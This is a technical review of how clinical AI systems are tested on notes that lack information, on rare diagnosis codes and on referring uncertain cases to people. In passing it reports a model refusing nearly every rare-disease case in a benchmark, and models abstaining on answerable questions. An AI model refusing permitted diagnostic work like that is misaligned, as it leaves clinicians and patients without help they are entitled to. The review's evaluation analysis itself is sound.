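| Qwen3 0.6B | 40.9% | 39.0% |

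Removing the most important fact from the questions made little difference to how often the models abstained. Models that abstained often without the fact also abstained often on the complete questions, and Qwen3 0.6B abstained slightly less when the fact was missing.

Machcha and colleagues emphasize that adding an option to abstain affected the models more than removing a fact from the question did, and describe this as safer abstention. The MedQA results give reason to doubt that it is safer for every model. When Qwen2.5 7B could abstain on complete questions, its accuracy fell from 54% to 38%. If its other answers stayed the same, about two-fifths of its abstentions replaced correct answers.

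None of the four GPT models in the study (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) abstained in any condition. GPT-4.1 still chose the original answer to 65% of the shortened questions, compared with 80% of the complete ones, so the remaining facts were often enough for a good guess. The prompt also discouraged abstaining. It told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, without explaining when to abstain.

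Some GPT results with step-by-step reasoning are identical to four decimal places for the complete and shortened questions, which suggests an error in the data.

Models that never abstained in the exam study may still abstain on other tests. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked four models 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record never stated, so the right answer was always "insufficient information". GPT-4o mini, which never abstained in the exam study, gave that answer 70% of the time with the full record and 90% of the time with only the latest visit.

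The other three models in ClinTraceBench also abstained less when they were given more text. Across all four, abstention ranged from 88% to 99% with the latest visit and from 70% to 91% with the full record. A long record may contain more details that resemble an answer. Testers should therefore measure abstention on records as long as those the system will read. None of the 1,500 questions had an answer, so the test cannot measure how often the models abstain when an answer exists.

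#### Checking the shortened questions by hand

Machcha and colleagues also asked annotators whether a clinician would abstain on a sample of the shortened questions. For 11 of 49, the annotators thought a clinician could still answer with confidence. An automatic rewrite can therefore leave a question answerable even when it removes the fact that seems most important.

The researchers compared these judgements with the answers of Qwen models:

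| | Model abstained | Model answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention appropriate | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Abstention unnecessary | 2 | 9 | 11 |

The study reports that the model abstained on 5 of the 38 questions where abstention was appropriate (13% recall) and that 5 of its 7 abstentions were appropriate (71% precision). This precision does not support the study's conclusion that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. The model abstained on 2 of the 11 questions that a clinician could answer (18%), a higher rate than on the questions where abstention was appropriate. Precision looks high only because abstention was appropriate for 78% of the sample, so abstaining at random would have had an expected precision of 78%. Seven abstentions are too few to show whether the model did better or worse than chance.

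#### Using the same prompt for both versions

Worked examples seemed to help some models. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3 8B abstained on 6% of complete MedQA questions and 29% of shortened ones, a much larger gap than without examples.

However, the examples in the prompt differed between the two conditions. The researchers drew the examples for the shortened questions from a pool in which abstaining was the correct answer to a quarter of the items, but it was never correct in the pool for the complete questions. Qwen3 8B may have been copying the examples rather than noticing the missing fact. A hospital does not know in advance which notes are incomplete, so a fair test uses the same prompt for both versions.

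### When the correct answer is missing

Models also tend to choose an answer when none of the options is right. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. Even the models that abstained most did so in fewer than 40% of cases.

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compares 23 models on fast medical decisions made without written reasoning. The models include two versions of Jev, which scores a list of possible answers instead of writing text, as well as similar models and ordinary language models.

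For the answer-removal test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions on diagnosis, coding and medical knowledge. For the optional-abstention test, they kept every option in 2,501 questions and added "abstain". The table shows seven of the models. Its last column gives the difference, in percentage points, between a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer and its original accuracy on all the questions.

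| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy after answer removal | Abstained when optional | Change in accuracy when abstention was optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3-27B | 82.5% | 67.0% | 2.9% | −0.4 |
| Gemma4-31B | 82.3% | 65.9% | 4.2% | +0.6 |
| Jev-1.14 | 77.7% | 66.3% | 4.4% | +0.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.1% | 62.9% | 41.3% | +5.7 |
| Kev-4B | 67.0% | 77.4% | 23.9% | +4.1 |
| MedGemma-4B | 59.3% | 4.7% | 0.8% | −0.1 |
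| GLiNER2.5-Decide | 24.6% | 40.4% | 59.9% | −3.5 |

Removing the answer lowered accuracy for 21 of the 23 models. Lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain the drop. D3-27B identified the answer as missing in only 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In the other 30%, it chose a wrong diagnosis or code.

A model that always chose "none of the above" would score 100% on answer removal, so the test also needs a measure of how often a model abstains when the correct answer is available. Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide, the two models that improved, both abstained often in that case, so their improvement may partly reflect a general preference for "none of the above".

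GLiNER2.5-Decide also seems to choose partly by position, since reordering the options changed its answer 72% of the time. "None of the above" replaced the correct answer in the same position, so a model that always picked the first option would get the same score. Position alone cannot explain the 16-point rise in GLiNER2.5-Decide's accuracy, but testers can remove this source of error by putting the new option in a random position.

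Optional abstention is useful if a model skips the questions it would get wrong. Most of the better models skipped few questions and gained little. Kev-4B skipped nearly a quarter. Its original answers, given without the option to abstain, were more accurate on the questions it kept (69%) than on the full set (64%), so it was skipping harder questions to some extent. But on the questions it kept, its answers with the option were 1.1 points less accurate than its original ones. The option had changed some of the answers it still gave, so a team that adds one should rerun the whole test set, including the easy notes.

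These results apply to models that answer immediately. A model that reasons first might do better, although in the exam study by Machcha and colleagues, turning on a reasoning mode made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain.

### Scoring uncertain answers

A study's abstention rate also depends on how it marks answers. *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models* (Zhu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) compared eight automatic marking methods with the judgement of two human annotators on 450 answers. The answers came from three small models that predicted diagnoses or where an emergency patient would go next, using text records and, in one of the three tasks, heart tracings as well.

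The annotators judged 229 answers correct and 221 incorrect, including 30 that were invalid or uncertain. A model judge, Gemma-4 31B, accepted 16 of those 30 as correct. It agreed with the annotators on all the other answers, so its overall agreement was 96%. That figure does not show that the judge was wrong on about half of the invalid or uncertain answers, which matter most for abstention.

The judge had no access to the correct answers. It converted each response into labels from the permitted list, and a program compared those labels with the reference. The judge apparently gave some uncertain responses a definite label that happened to match the reference. The model that extracted answers in the MedCounterFact study made the same kind of error.

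Exact matching, which ignored differences such as capitals and punctuation, accepted none of the 221 incorrect answers and rejected 4 of the 229 correct ones. The researchers chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, so these counts do not estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

Exact matching can also miss abstentions that are worded unexpectedly. The parser in *ClinTraceBench* initially missed some that used synonyms or ran to several sentences. Requiring one fixed phrase, such as "cannot be determined", makes abstentions easy to count and gives a judge less to interpret. Testers who still need a judge should check it on a sample containing only uncertain answers.

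### Making abstention more accurate

#### A label with a definition

The simplest remedy is a "cannot be determined" label with a narrow definition. For triage, the definition might be "Use this label only if the note lacks a fact that could change the level of urgency. Name the missing fact." Reviewers can then check whether that fact is missing, which is quicker than repeating the triage decision.

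The evidence for the definition is indirect. Machcha and colleagues offered an undefined option and found little sign that most models used it selectively, but they did not test a defined one. Physicians seem able to follow such a definition. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a rubric told physicians to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently, and they abstained more often as the questions got harder.

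A developer could also have software abstain whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold, but confidence can be high even when the model is missing a fact.

#### A request for the missing fact

A question is more useful than an abstention when someone is available to answer it. A triage system could ask "Is the redness spreading?" and then assign a label. A cancer registry usually cannot ask the patient, but it can send a query to the clinician who wrote the report.

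The model still has to judge when it has enough evidence. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models psychiatric cases in stages and let them abstain until the evidence supported a diagnosis. Some waited too long, while others, including Claude Opus 4.6 and MedGemma-27B, often decided too early. Revealing the evidence in stages widened the difference between the two groups. A system that asks questions therefore needs a limit on how many it can ask, and a person to take over at that limit.

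#### Training that rewards abstention

A team that trains its own model can reward it for abstaining when a task lacks information. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried this on general tasks rather than clinical text in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Some of the tasks were school mathematics problems missing one necessary number, paired with complete versions.

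Before this training, the models often mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then kept going, and sometimes made up a value. The researchers used a reward that favours stopping at that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × outcome − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) ÷ *n*

The outcome is 1 if the model correctly answers or abstains, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention the missing information. Suppose *k* is 5. If the model writes 20 sentences and then abstains, its reward is 0.625. If it abstains after 6 sentences, its reward is 0.917. If it writes 20 sentences and then guesses, its reward is 0.125.

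Abstention on unanswerable tasks rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, or 14.7 according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable tasks fell by 3 points. A simpler reward based only on the outcome also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points, so the extra term may mainly save computation. The models' reasoning was 44% shorter with the extra term.

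These results are promising, but the four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The same judge model scored the training and test answers, so some of the improvement could come from learning phrases that the judge accepts. About 40% of the training tasks had an answer, and a hospital that tried this on its own notes would need a similar mix of answerable and unanswerable tasks. A model trained only on notes that do not settle the answer could earn the full outcome reward by always abstaining.

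### When abstaining is too easy

The main argument against an abstention option is that a model may abstain on difficult notes, including ones a competent reader could label. Good evidence supports this concern. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on more than a third of complete exam questions. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, the models that abstained more when information was lacking generally also abstained more when it was sufficient.

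Removing the option would only bring back the guesses, whereas reporting the unwarranted rate shows how much the option costs. Suppose a team compares two prompts on 10,000 notes, 5% of them unsettled:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted abstention rate | 60% | 80% |
| Unwarranted abstention rate | 8% | 30% |
| Unsettled notes that still get a label | 200 | 100 |
| Settled notes sent to a person | 760 | 2,850 |

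Prompt B has a clearly better warranted rate than prompt A. It catches 100 more unsettled notes, but it also sends reviewers 2,090 more notes that did not need review, or about 21 for each additional one it catches. The extra reviewing might be worthwhile if the unsettled notes include possible emergencies, but probably not if the task is to record which arm had the cut.

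## Rare diseases and rare codes

Some notes clearly support one code, but it is a code the system has rarely or never seen. The system may then invent a code, choose a similar one or choose a common one. Only an invented code is an invalid label, so a test that checks only whether each code exists will miss the other errors.

### The long tail

Many hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10, the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. A few codes, such as those for diabetes, appear very often, while thousands appear rarely. Researchers call this pattern a *long tail*.

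Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Biased Attention over Directed Bipartite Graphs for Long-Tail ICD Coding*, give figures for MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital that many coding studies use. Over 70% of its 26,096 distinct ICD-10 codes occur fewer than ten times. The 122,309 documents have about 16 codes each, or nearly two million in all, so these rare codes make up less than a tenth of all codes assigned. The usual test set contains only 9,159 of the distinct codes, so a score on it shows almost nothing about performance on the other two-thirds.

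A rare code may describe a rare disease, an unusual accident or an uncommon detail of a common illness. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Many rare diseases have no ICD code of their own. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMIC-RD* that over half of the codes in Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, have no direct ICD equivalent. A test that uses ICD codes to find patients with rare diseases will therefore miss many of those patients.

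### Reporting by frequency band

Suppose 1,000 notes need one code each. Ten common codes cover 900 of the notes, and 50 rare codes cover the other 100, at two notes per code.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on notes with common codes | 720 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Correct on notes with rare codes | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 81% |
| Average recall over the 60 codes | 47% | 15% |

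If a hospital replaced system A with system B, its accuracy would rise by five points, even though system B never finds a rare code.

When each note needs several codes, researchers usually report *micro-F1*, which adds up the correct, wrong and missed codes over all labels before calculating F1. Common codes dominate this score, as they dominate accuracy. Macro-F1 gives rare codes equal weight, but a single average over thousands of codes does not show where a system fails, so it helps to score each frequency band separately.

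Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, trained small language models to code MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. One version wrote ICD codes directly. Another, SemICD, wrote new identifiers in which codes with similar meanings begin the same way. Acute systolic and acute diastolic heart failure, for example, share the first two of their three parts. These are the results for the smallest model, on diagnosis codes only:

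| Times the code appears in the training data | Number of codes | Micro-F1, direct codes | Micro-F1, SemICD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 444 | 60.8% | 63.2% |
| 101 to 500 | 887 | 37.7% | 41.7% |
| 51 to 100 | 760 | 25.3% | 29.1% |
| 11 to 50 | 2,711 | 16.0% | 19.0% |
| 1 to 10 | 11,279 | 3.5% | 4.2% |

SemICD's overall micro-F1 was 56.4%, but the model scored 4.2% on the rarest band, which contains 70% of the codes. Both versions used constrained decoding, so every code they returned was real.

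A wrong code can belong to a different frequency band from the correct one, so testers need a rule for where to count the error. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts each missed code in its own band and each false alarm in the band of the code the system gave. If a system gives a common code instead of a rare one, recall falls in the rare band and precision falls in the common band.

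Reports should also give the counts that define each band, because researchers define "rare" differently. Yock and colleagues count codes with up to 100 training examples as rare. *ShifaMind* (2026) uses only the 50 most common codes in its data, and the rarest code in its "tail" group, for a raised white blood cell count, appears in 9,435 admissions. A high score on that group is not evidence of how well a model handles a code with five examples. Each band also needs enough test notes to support a claim about it.

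### Three kinds of coding error

Suppose a note reads "Known acute intermittent porphyria, admitted with severe abdominal pain." Porphyria is a rare disorder of the chemistry that makes part of hemoglobin, and the right code is E80.21. A system could get it wrong in three ways:

| Output | What the code means | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| E80.99 | Nothing | A code that does not exist |
| E80.0 | A different porphyria, which mainly affects the skin | A real code that is wrong for the patient |
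| R10.9 | Unspecified abdominal pain | A common code in place of a rare one |

#### Codes that do not exist

Fairly recent models still invent many codes when they can't look them up. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, a medical terminology that gives each concept a long numeric code. Without a search tool, 18% to 54% of the codes the models returned were invalid. Nearly all the invalid codes had the wrong check digit, a final digit calculated from the others to catch typing errors.

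The phrases most likely to get an invented number were mostly abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as "WBC" for white blood cell count. Rare concepts were not the main source of these errors.

Software can catch invented codes by looking each one up in the official list. Checking only the check digit is less reliable, because a random final digit is right one time in ten. A lookup does not catch real codes that are assigned incorrectly. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a system that returned no codes from outside the official list, yet 12% of the codes it assigned were wrong.

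#### Real codes that are wrong for the patient

A real code can be wrong because the model misread the note. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model mistook an ordinary hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, and assigned a diabetes code.

#### Common codes in place of rare ones

Choosing a common code over a rare one can improve average accuracy. Suppose the wording of a note is ten times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one, but the common disease is 100 times as frequent. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favor of the common disease. A system built to maximize accuracy will choose the common code for every such note, and will be wrong whenever the patient has the rare disease.

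Testers can detect this habit by counting how often the system assigns the codes in each band. If 100 notes need a rare code and the system assigns rare codes only 20 times, its recall on them cannot exceed 20%. The codes it assigned to the remaining notes will show whether it chose common ones or left the diagnosis out.

### Retrieving candidate codes

The most direct remedy for invented codes is to give the model a short list of real ones. This method, *retrieve-then-select*, has three steps:

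1. A model extracts the phrases that need a code, such as "acute intermittent porphyria".
2. A search engine compares each phrase with the descriptions of all the codes and returns the closest matches.
3. A model selects one of those candidates, or none.

de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, tested the third step on 33 models. They used 437 short expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, taken from real searches for codes in ICPC-2, a classification for primary care. For each expression, a search of 73,563 terms returned between 10 and 200 candidates. The prompt told the model to return one code, or an empty answer if no candidate was good enough.

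At their best list length, 28 of the 33 models had an F1 score above 0.8, and most models almost never invented a code. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was an exception because only 1.5% of its responses followed the required format.

A simple baseline that always took the first search result scored 0.804. The median model scored 0.844 and the best, GPT-4.5 preview, scored 0.874, so the models' scores came mostly from the search engine. The study is weak evidence about rare codes because the expressions were much easier to code than whole notes and it did not report results by frequency. The models it tested are also now old.

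#### The ceiling

A model cannot select a code that the search did not return:

recall = share of correct codes on the candidate list × share of those that the model selects

Suppose the search retrieves 95% of the correct common codes but only 60% of the correct rare ones, and the model selects 90% of the correct codes retrieved. Recall is then about 86% for common codes and 54% for rare ones. Even a perfect model could not raise recall for rare codes above 60%, so each time the system misses a correct code, testers should record whether the search retrieved it.

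In the ICPC-2 test, the search was seldom the main problem. When de Almeida and colleagues counted only expressions for which the search had returned a correct code, no model's best score rose by more than about four points. The models had more trouble when no candidate fitted, because they tended to choose one anyway instead of returning the empty answer. Other models do much the same on exam questions with the correct option removed.

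#### Whole discharge summaries

Searching is harder when the system has to code a whole hospital stay. Yock and colleagues gave newer models nine tools for searching the official US code index, reading the coding rules and submitting codes. The software rejected any code that no search had returned. They compared this set-up with PLM-ICD, a conventional classifier trained on MIMIC-IV, and CodeSeeker, in which a language model follows a fixed series of steps. The table gives micro-F1 on 150 discharge summaries:

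| System | Rare (0 to 100 training examples) | Uncommon (101 to 1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with nine tools | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |

The classifier did best on common codes, and CodeSeeker did best on rare ones by a wide margin. Without tools, Opus 4.6 scored only 0.182 on rare codes. Tools mostly helped the model avoid wrong codes. Precision rose from 13% to 32%, while recall rose only from 32% to 40%.

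CodeSeeker's lead on rare codes did not extend to injuries. A patient who breaks a wrist in a fall at home may need a code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. On such codes in 153 notes that needed them, CodeSeeker with Opus 4.6 had an F1 of at most 0.03 in every frequency band, while Opus with the nine tools scored between 0.28 and 0.36. Reporting results only by frequency would have hidden this failure, so testers should also report them by type of code.

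When models with the nine tools missed an injury code, it was usually because no search had returned it (66% to 86% of missed codes, depending on their type). Codes for the place of an accident were especially hard to find, because the coding rules require them even when nothing in the note prompts a search. Most false alarms were codes that the model had looked up in the official list and still submitted.

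These scores probably understate how well all the systems work. Some reference codes in MIMIC-IV are for conditions that don't appear in the discharge summary, so no system given only the summary could find them reliably.

### Checking a code against its neighbours

Many wrong codes are close to the right one. ICD-10 is a tree in which each level adds detail, and only the codes at the ends of the branches are valid for billing. Yuan and colleagues tested several models on 120 outpatient notes that two experts had coded. Claude Haiku 3 had an F1 of 41.6% when codes had to match exactly, but 54.6% when a match up to two levels higher also counted. Most of these near misses were at the last or second-last level, where codes distinguish left from right or a disease with complications from one without.

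The researchers added a verification step to correct near misses. For each code the model had generated, software collected codes on nearby branches of the tree and codes linked to it in the official index. A model then reread the note and chose the best candidate. In one case, this changed a code for pain in the right knee to the correct one for the left.

The last column below shows the F1 that a perfect choice among the candidates would have achieved.

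| Model | Before verification | After verification | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 24.8% | 29.4% | 31.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 41.6% | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 55.6% | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 3, trained on 67 notes | 56.9% | 57.6% | 67.3% |

Verification helped the weaker systems but barely improved the stronger ones. Yuan and colleagues report that Haiku 3 improved by up to 16 points, from 41.6% to 57.6%. Training on 67 coded notes produced nearly all of that gain, and verification added only 0.7 points to the trained model.

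A stronger model generates more correct codes, so the verification step has more chances to replace a correct code with a wrong one. In a separate test in which the right code was always among the candidates, a later version of Sonnet 3.5 chose it 82% of the time from the full set of neighbours. If the step worked equally well on the codes that Sonnet generated, it would recover about 9 of the 11 points available but lose about 10 points by replacing correct codes. This calculation is rough because it treats F1 as the share of codes that are correct, but the result is close to the table, which shows no change. Software could reduce these losses by replacing a code only when the verifying model is clearly more confident in the new one.

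The format of the candidates also affects accuracy. In the separate test, Sonnet did best when it was given only their descriptions. It chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 77% when it was given both codes and descriptions.

Verification also cannot recover a diagnosis when the model generates no code near the correct one. Choosing a better neighbour does not solve *overcoding* either, which is the assignment of codes that the record does not need. Models often coded both a disease and a symptom it explained, such as a displaced spinal disc and difficulty walking. Yuan and colleagues consider overcoding better than undercoding because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than spot a missing one. That is reasonable if a coder reviews the output, but without review the extra codes go straight into bills and research data.

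The study did not report results by code frequency. Verification could help with rare codes, since a rare code may be a neighbour of a common one, but it could also replace a correct rare code with a more familiar one.

### Training methods for rare codes

Other researchers have tried to teach models more about codes with few examples by adding written information about each code, data on which codes occur together, or synthetic notes.

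#### Contrastive learning and added descriptions

*CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) combines several of these ideas in one classifier. For each code, the classifier starts with a list of terms: the official description, synonyms from a medical database, and abbreviations and common phrases generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The list gives the classifier something to match even if it has seen only one or two notes with the code.

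The classifier also uses *label-aware contrastive learning*. During training, it takes the part of the note that supports a code and measures its similarity, *s*, to the correct code and to 128 wrong ones, some of them chosen because they are easy to confuse with the right one. Training tries to bring this ratio close to 1:

ratio = e^(*s*/0.1) for the correct code ÷ sum of e^(*s*/0.1) over all the codes compared

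Suppose the correct code has a similarity of 0.6 and the only wrong code has a similarity of 0.5. The ratio is 0.73. If training raises the correct code's similarity to 0.8 and lowers the wrong code's to 0.4, the ratio rises to 0.98, and the classifier is less likely to confuse the two codes.

On MIMIC-IV codes with 1 to 10 training examples, CoLa-ICD had a micro-F1 of 0.204, compared with 0.127 for GKI-ICD, the best earlier system in the comparison. Removing the added terms lowered CoLa-ICD's score the most, to 0.155. Removing contrastive learning lowered it to 0.173, and removing a graph of codes that often occur together lowered it to 0.181.

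This is a large relative gain, but an F1 of 0.204 means that at least one of precision and recall is no higher than about 20%, so the system is still far from reliable on these codes.

#### Codes that occur together

Chen and colleagues make more use of codes that occur together. For example, urea cycle disorder, a rare inherited disease, often causes acidosis, a common complication. Their model, ProBias, calculates how often each common code appears in notes with a given rare code, and uses these rates to add information from the common codes to its representation of the rare one. It adds no information in the other direction.

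ProBias raised macro-F1 on MIMIC-IV to 7.7%, from 6.3% for the best earlier result in its comparison. Micro-F1 barely changed, from 58.5% to 58.7%, as one would expect if the gains were mainly on rare codes. The rates for rare codes are less reliable because they come from very few patients. If two of three patients with a disease also have acidosis, the observed rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 99%.

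#### Synthetic notes

Vo, Wu and Ding (2026) tried to supply the missing examples in *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes*. They had a language model write about 90,000 discharge summaries covering 7,902 codes, then used the summaries to continue training two existing classifiers. For a code with few real examples, they copied the full set of codes from a real patient who had it. For a code with none, they took the codes of a patient with a closely related code and replaced that code with the missing one.

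Macro-F1 rose by 0.7 points for PLM-ICD and 0.9 points for GKI-ICD. Vo and colleagues concede that the effect on accuracy was small and may not justify the computation required. The synthetic notes may not account for all of the gains, because the study did not compare training on them with the same amount of extra training on real notes.

The paper also shows how easy it is to include a nonexistent code by mistake. Its example of a code with no real notes is N18.23, for stage 3 kidney disease, but ICD-10-CM has no such code and lists stage 3 as N18.3. The experiments used the older ICD-9 codes, so this mistake may not have affected the results.

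#### Comparing the gains

All three methods have macro-F1 scores on MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital:

| System | Macro-F1, MIMIC-III | Macro-F1, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GKI-ICD | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| GKI-ICD with synthetic notes | 13.2% | Not reported |
| CoLa-ICD | 13.5% | 10.8% |
| ProBias | 14.2% | 7.7% |

ProBias scores higher on MIMIC-III and CoLa-ICD scores higher on MIMIC-IV, so neither is clearly better. CoLa-ICD has stronger evidence on rare codes because it reports results separately for each frequency band. Synthetic notes look like the least worthwhile of the three approaches.

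A hospital may gain more from a strong language model that can search the official codes than from these training methods. CodeSeeker beat PLM-ICD by 33 points on rare codes, far more than any of the training methods added, although the studies define "rare" differently and no one appears to have compared the methods directly. The PLM-ICD classifier was still better on common codes, so a hospital could reasonably test a combination of the two. It should check the results carefully, because giving PLM-ICD's suggestions to the models with nine tools helped GPT-5.2 on rare codes but hurt Opus 4.6, which searched less when it had them.

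### Diagnosing rare diseases from hospital records

Coding usually starts from a diagnosis a clinician has written down. Suggesting a rare diagnosis from the patient's findings is harder, and results depend heavily on how testers prepare those findings.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues built MIMIC-RD from the real hospital records of 1,000 patients sampled from MIMIC-IV. They used language models to search the patients' notes for rare diseases listed in Orphanet and found mentions in 223 patients. Four medical students checked whether each mention was a genuine rare disease in that patient, and the researchers kept those on which at least three agreed. This left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses, covering 120 diseases.

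The researchers then used language models to extract each patient's symptoms, signs and other abnormal findings from the discharge summary. Five open models received this list, without the note itself, and named the ten likeliest rare diseases in order. The table shows how often the recorded disease came first or anywhere in the ten:

| Model | First | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 40.1% |
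| Qwen 3 32B | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Mixtral 70B | 6.8% | 22.6% |

Even the best model missed about 60% of the diseases. OpenBioLLM, a Llama 3 model with extra medical training, did much worse than Llama 3.3, so medical training does not guarantee better results on rare diseases.

Most earlier tests give the model a clean list of symptoms. The four collections in RareBench, on which Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every case, have far fewer findings per patient than MIMIC-RD, which averages 128. In a curated case, someone has usually chosen the findings for their relevance to the disease. A discharge summary also contains findings from the patient's other illnesses, the treatment and the reason for the admission. A model that does well on a clean list may not recognize which of 128 findings matter.

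However, MIMIC-RD may make the task harder than it is for a clinician. The list leaves out the order of events and much of the context in a full note, and the extraction step can miss or misread findings. The rare disease may also have had little to do with the admission, in which case the summary might contain few clues to it.

Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that missing information does not explain most of the failures, because nearly all patients had at least one finding that Orphanet lists for their disease. This is weak evidence, since a single finding can be associated with more than 1,000 rare diseases. In their data, patients whose disease the models missed had fewer of its typical findings, so some of those cases may have been impossible to diagnose from the findings provided.

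The results also cover only five open models, all now old, so they don't show how well current models would do. Scores from other studies can't easily fill this gap. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* notes that published results varied widely even when studies used the same cases, and suggests that graders may have differed over whether an answer matched the correct diagnosis. Testers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which Orphanet entries count as a match for each disease, including whether a broader category is enough.

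Tests on past cases also cannot show whether a model would change what a doctor does. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) addresses this with a randomized trial in which doctors had help from RaDaR, an open model built for rare diseases. Such a trial can measure whether doctors accept correct suggestions and whether wrong ones lead them away from diagnoses they would have made alone.

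## Deciding which cases go to a person

A person has to read every note that the system returns no usable answer for. A hospital may also want someone to check labels that are likely to be wrong. Some notes need review because the model abstains. The software around the model can find others by checking the model's confidence, how many labels remain plausible, or whether a second model agrees.

### Accepting labels above a threshold

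In *selective prediction*, software accepts the system's label for a note if the system's confidence in it is above a threshold, and sends the other notes to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between errors and rejected cases.

Testers can choose a threshold using a *risk-coverage curve*. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), an image study, describes building the curve by keeping only the most confident share of the test cases, calculating the error rate among those, and repeating this for every share from a single case to all of them. Coverage here means the share of notes whose label the software accepts, so a usable label no longer counts if its confidence is below the threshold.

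These are five points on the curve of an invented system that labels 1,000 notes:

| Confidence needed | Labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Error rate | Notes for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 850 | 51 | 6% | 150 |
| 90% | 700 | 21 | 3% | 300 |
| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |
| 99% | 300 | 6 | 2% | 700 |

The last step sends another 200 notes to a person without lowering the error rate. Some wrong labels have very high confidence, so no threshold will catch them.

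In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) tried selective prediction on 5,000 orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. They used a conventional classifier with six categories, such as spinal and hip problems. The system accepted a label only if the classifier's confidence was high enough, the symptoms in the note supported the label, and a check for language problems found none. It accepted 72.3% of the labels, and 84.4% of those were correct. Accepting every label would have given 71.5% accuracy.

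These percentages imply that about 1,425 labels were wrong, of which the rule caught about 860 and missed about 560. Reviewers would have found an error in roughly three of every five notes they received, which is a good use of their time. The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show how well clinicians would have corrected the notes sent to them.

### Weighing a review against an error

A review is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of an error times the cost of that error, the same condition that makes a missing answer better than a guess. If *p* is the probability that the label is right, the chance of an error is 1 − *p*, so a note should go to a person when:

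*p* < 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of error)

If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the software should send a note to a person whenever the label has less than a 95% chance of being right. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so they can be in any unit. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result as Chow's rule, with the cost of an error set to 1.

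With these costs, the invented system above has a total cost of 10,000 if it accepts everything, 3,600 with a threshold of 90%, 3,500 with 95% and 4,100 with 99%.

The rule assumes reviewers are always right. If they get 3% of notes wrong, their errors raise the average cost of a review from 5 to 8, and the threshold falls to 92%.

Triage also needs different penalties for different errors. Suppose the system gives a message a 96% chance of being self-care, 1% of schedule-visit and 3% of emergency-referral. Self-care passes the 95% threshold. But if the penalty is 1,000 for sending an emergency home and 20 for missing a routine appointment, accepting "self-care" has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 20 = 30.2, six times the penalty assigned to a review.

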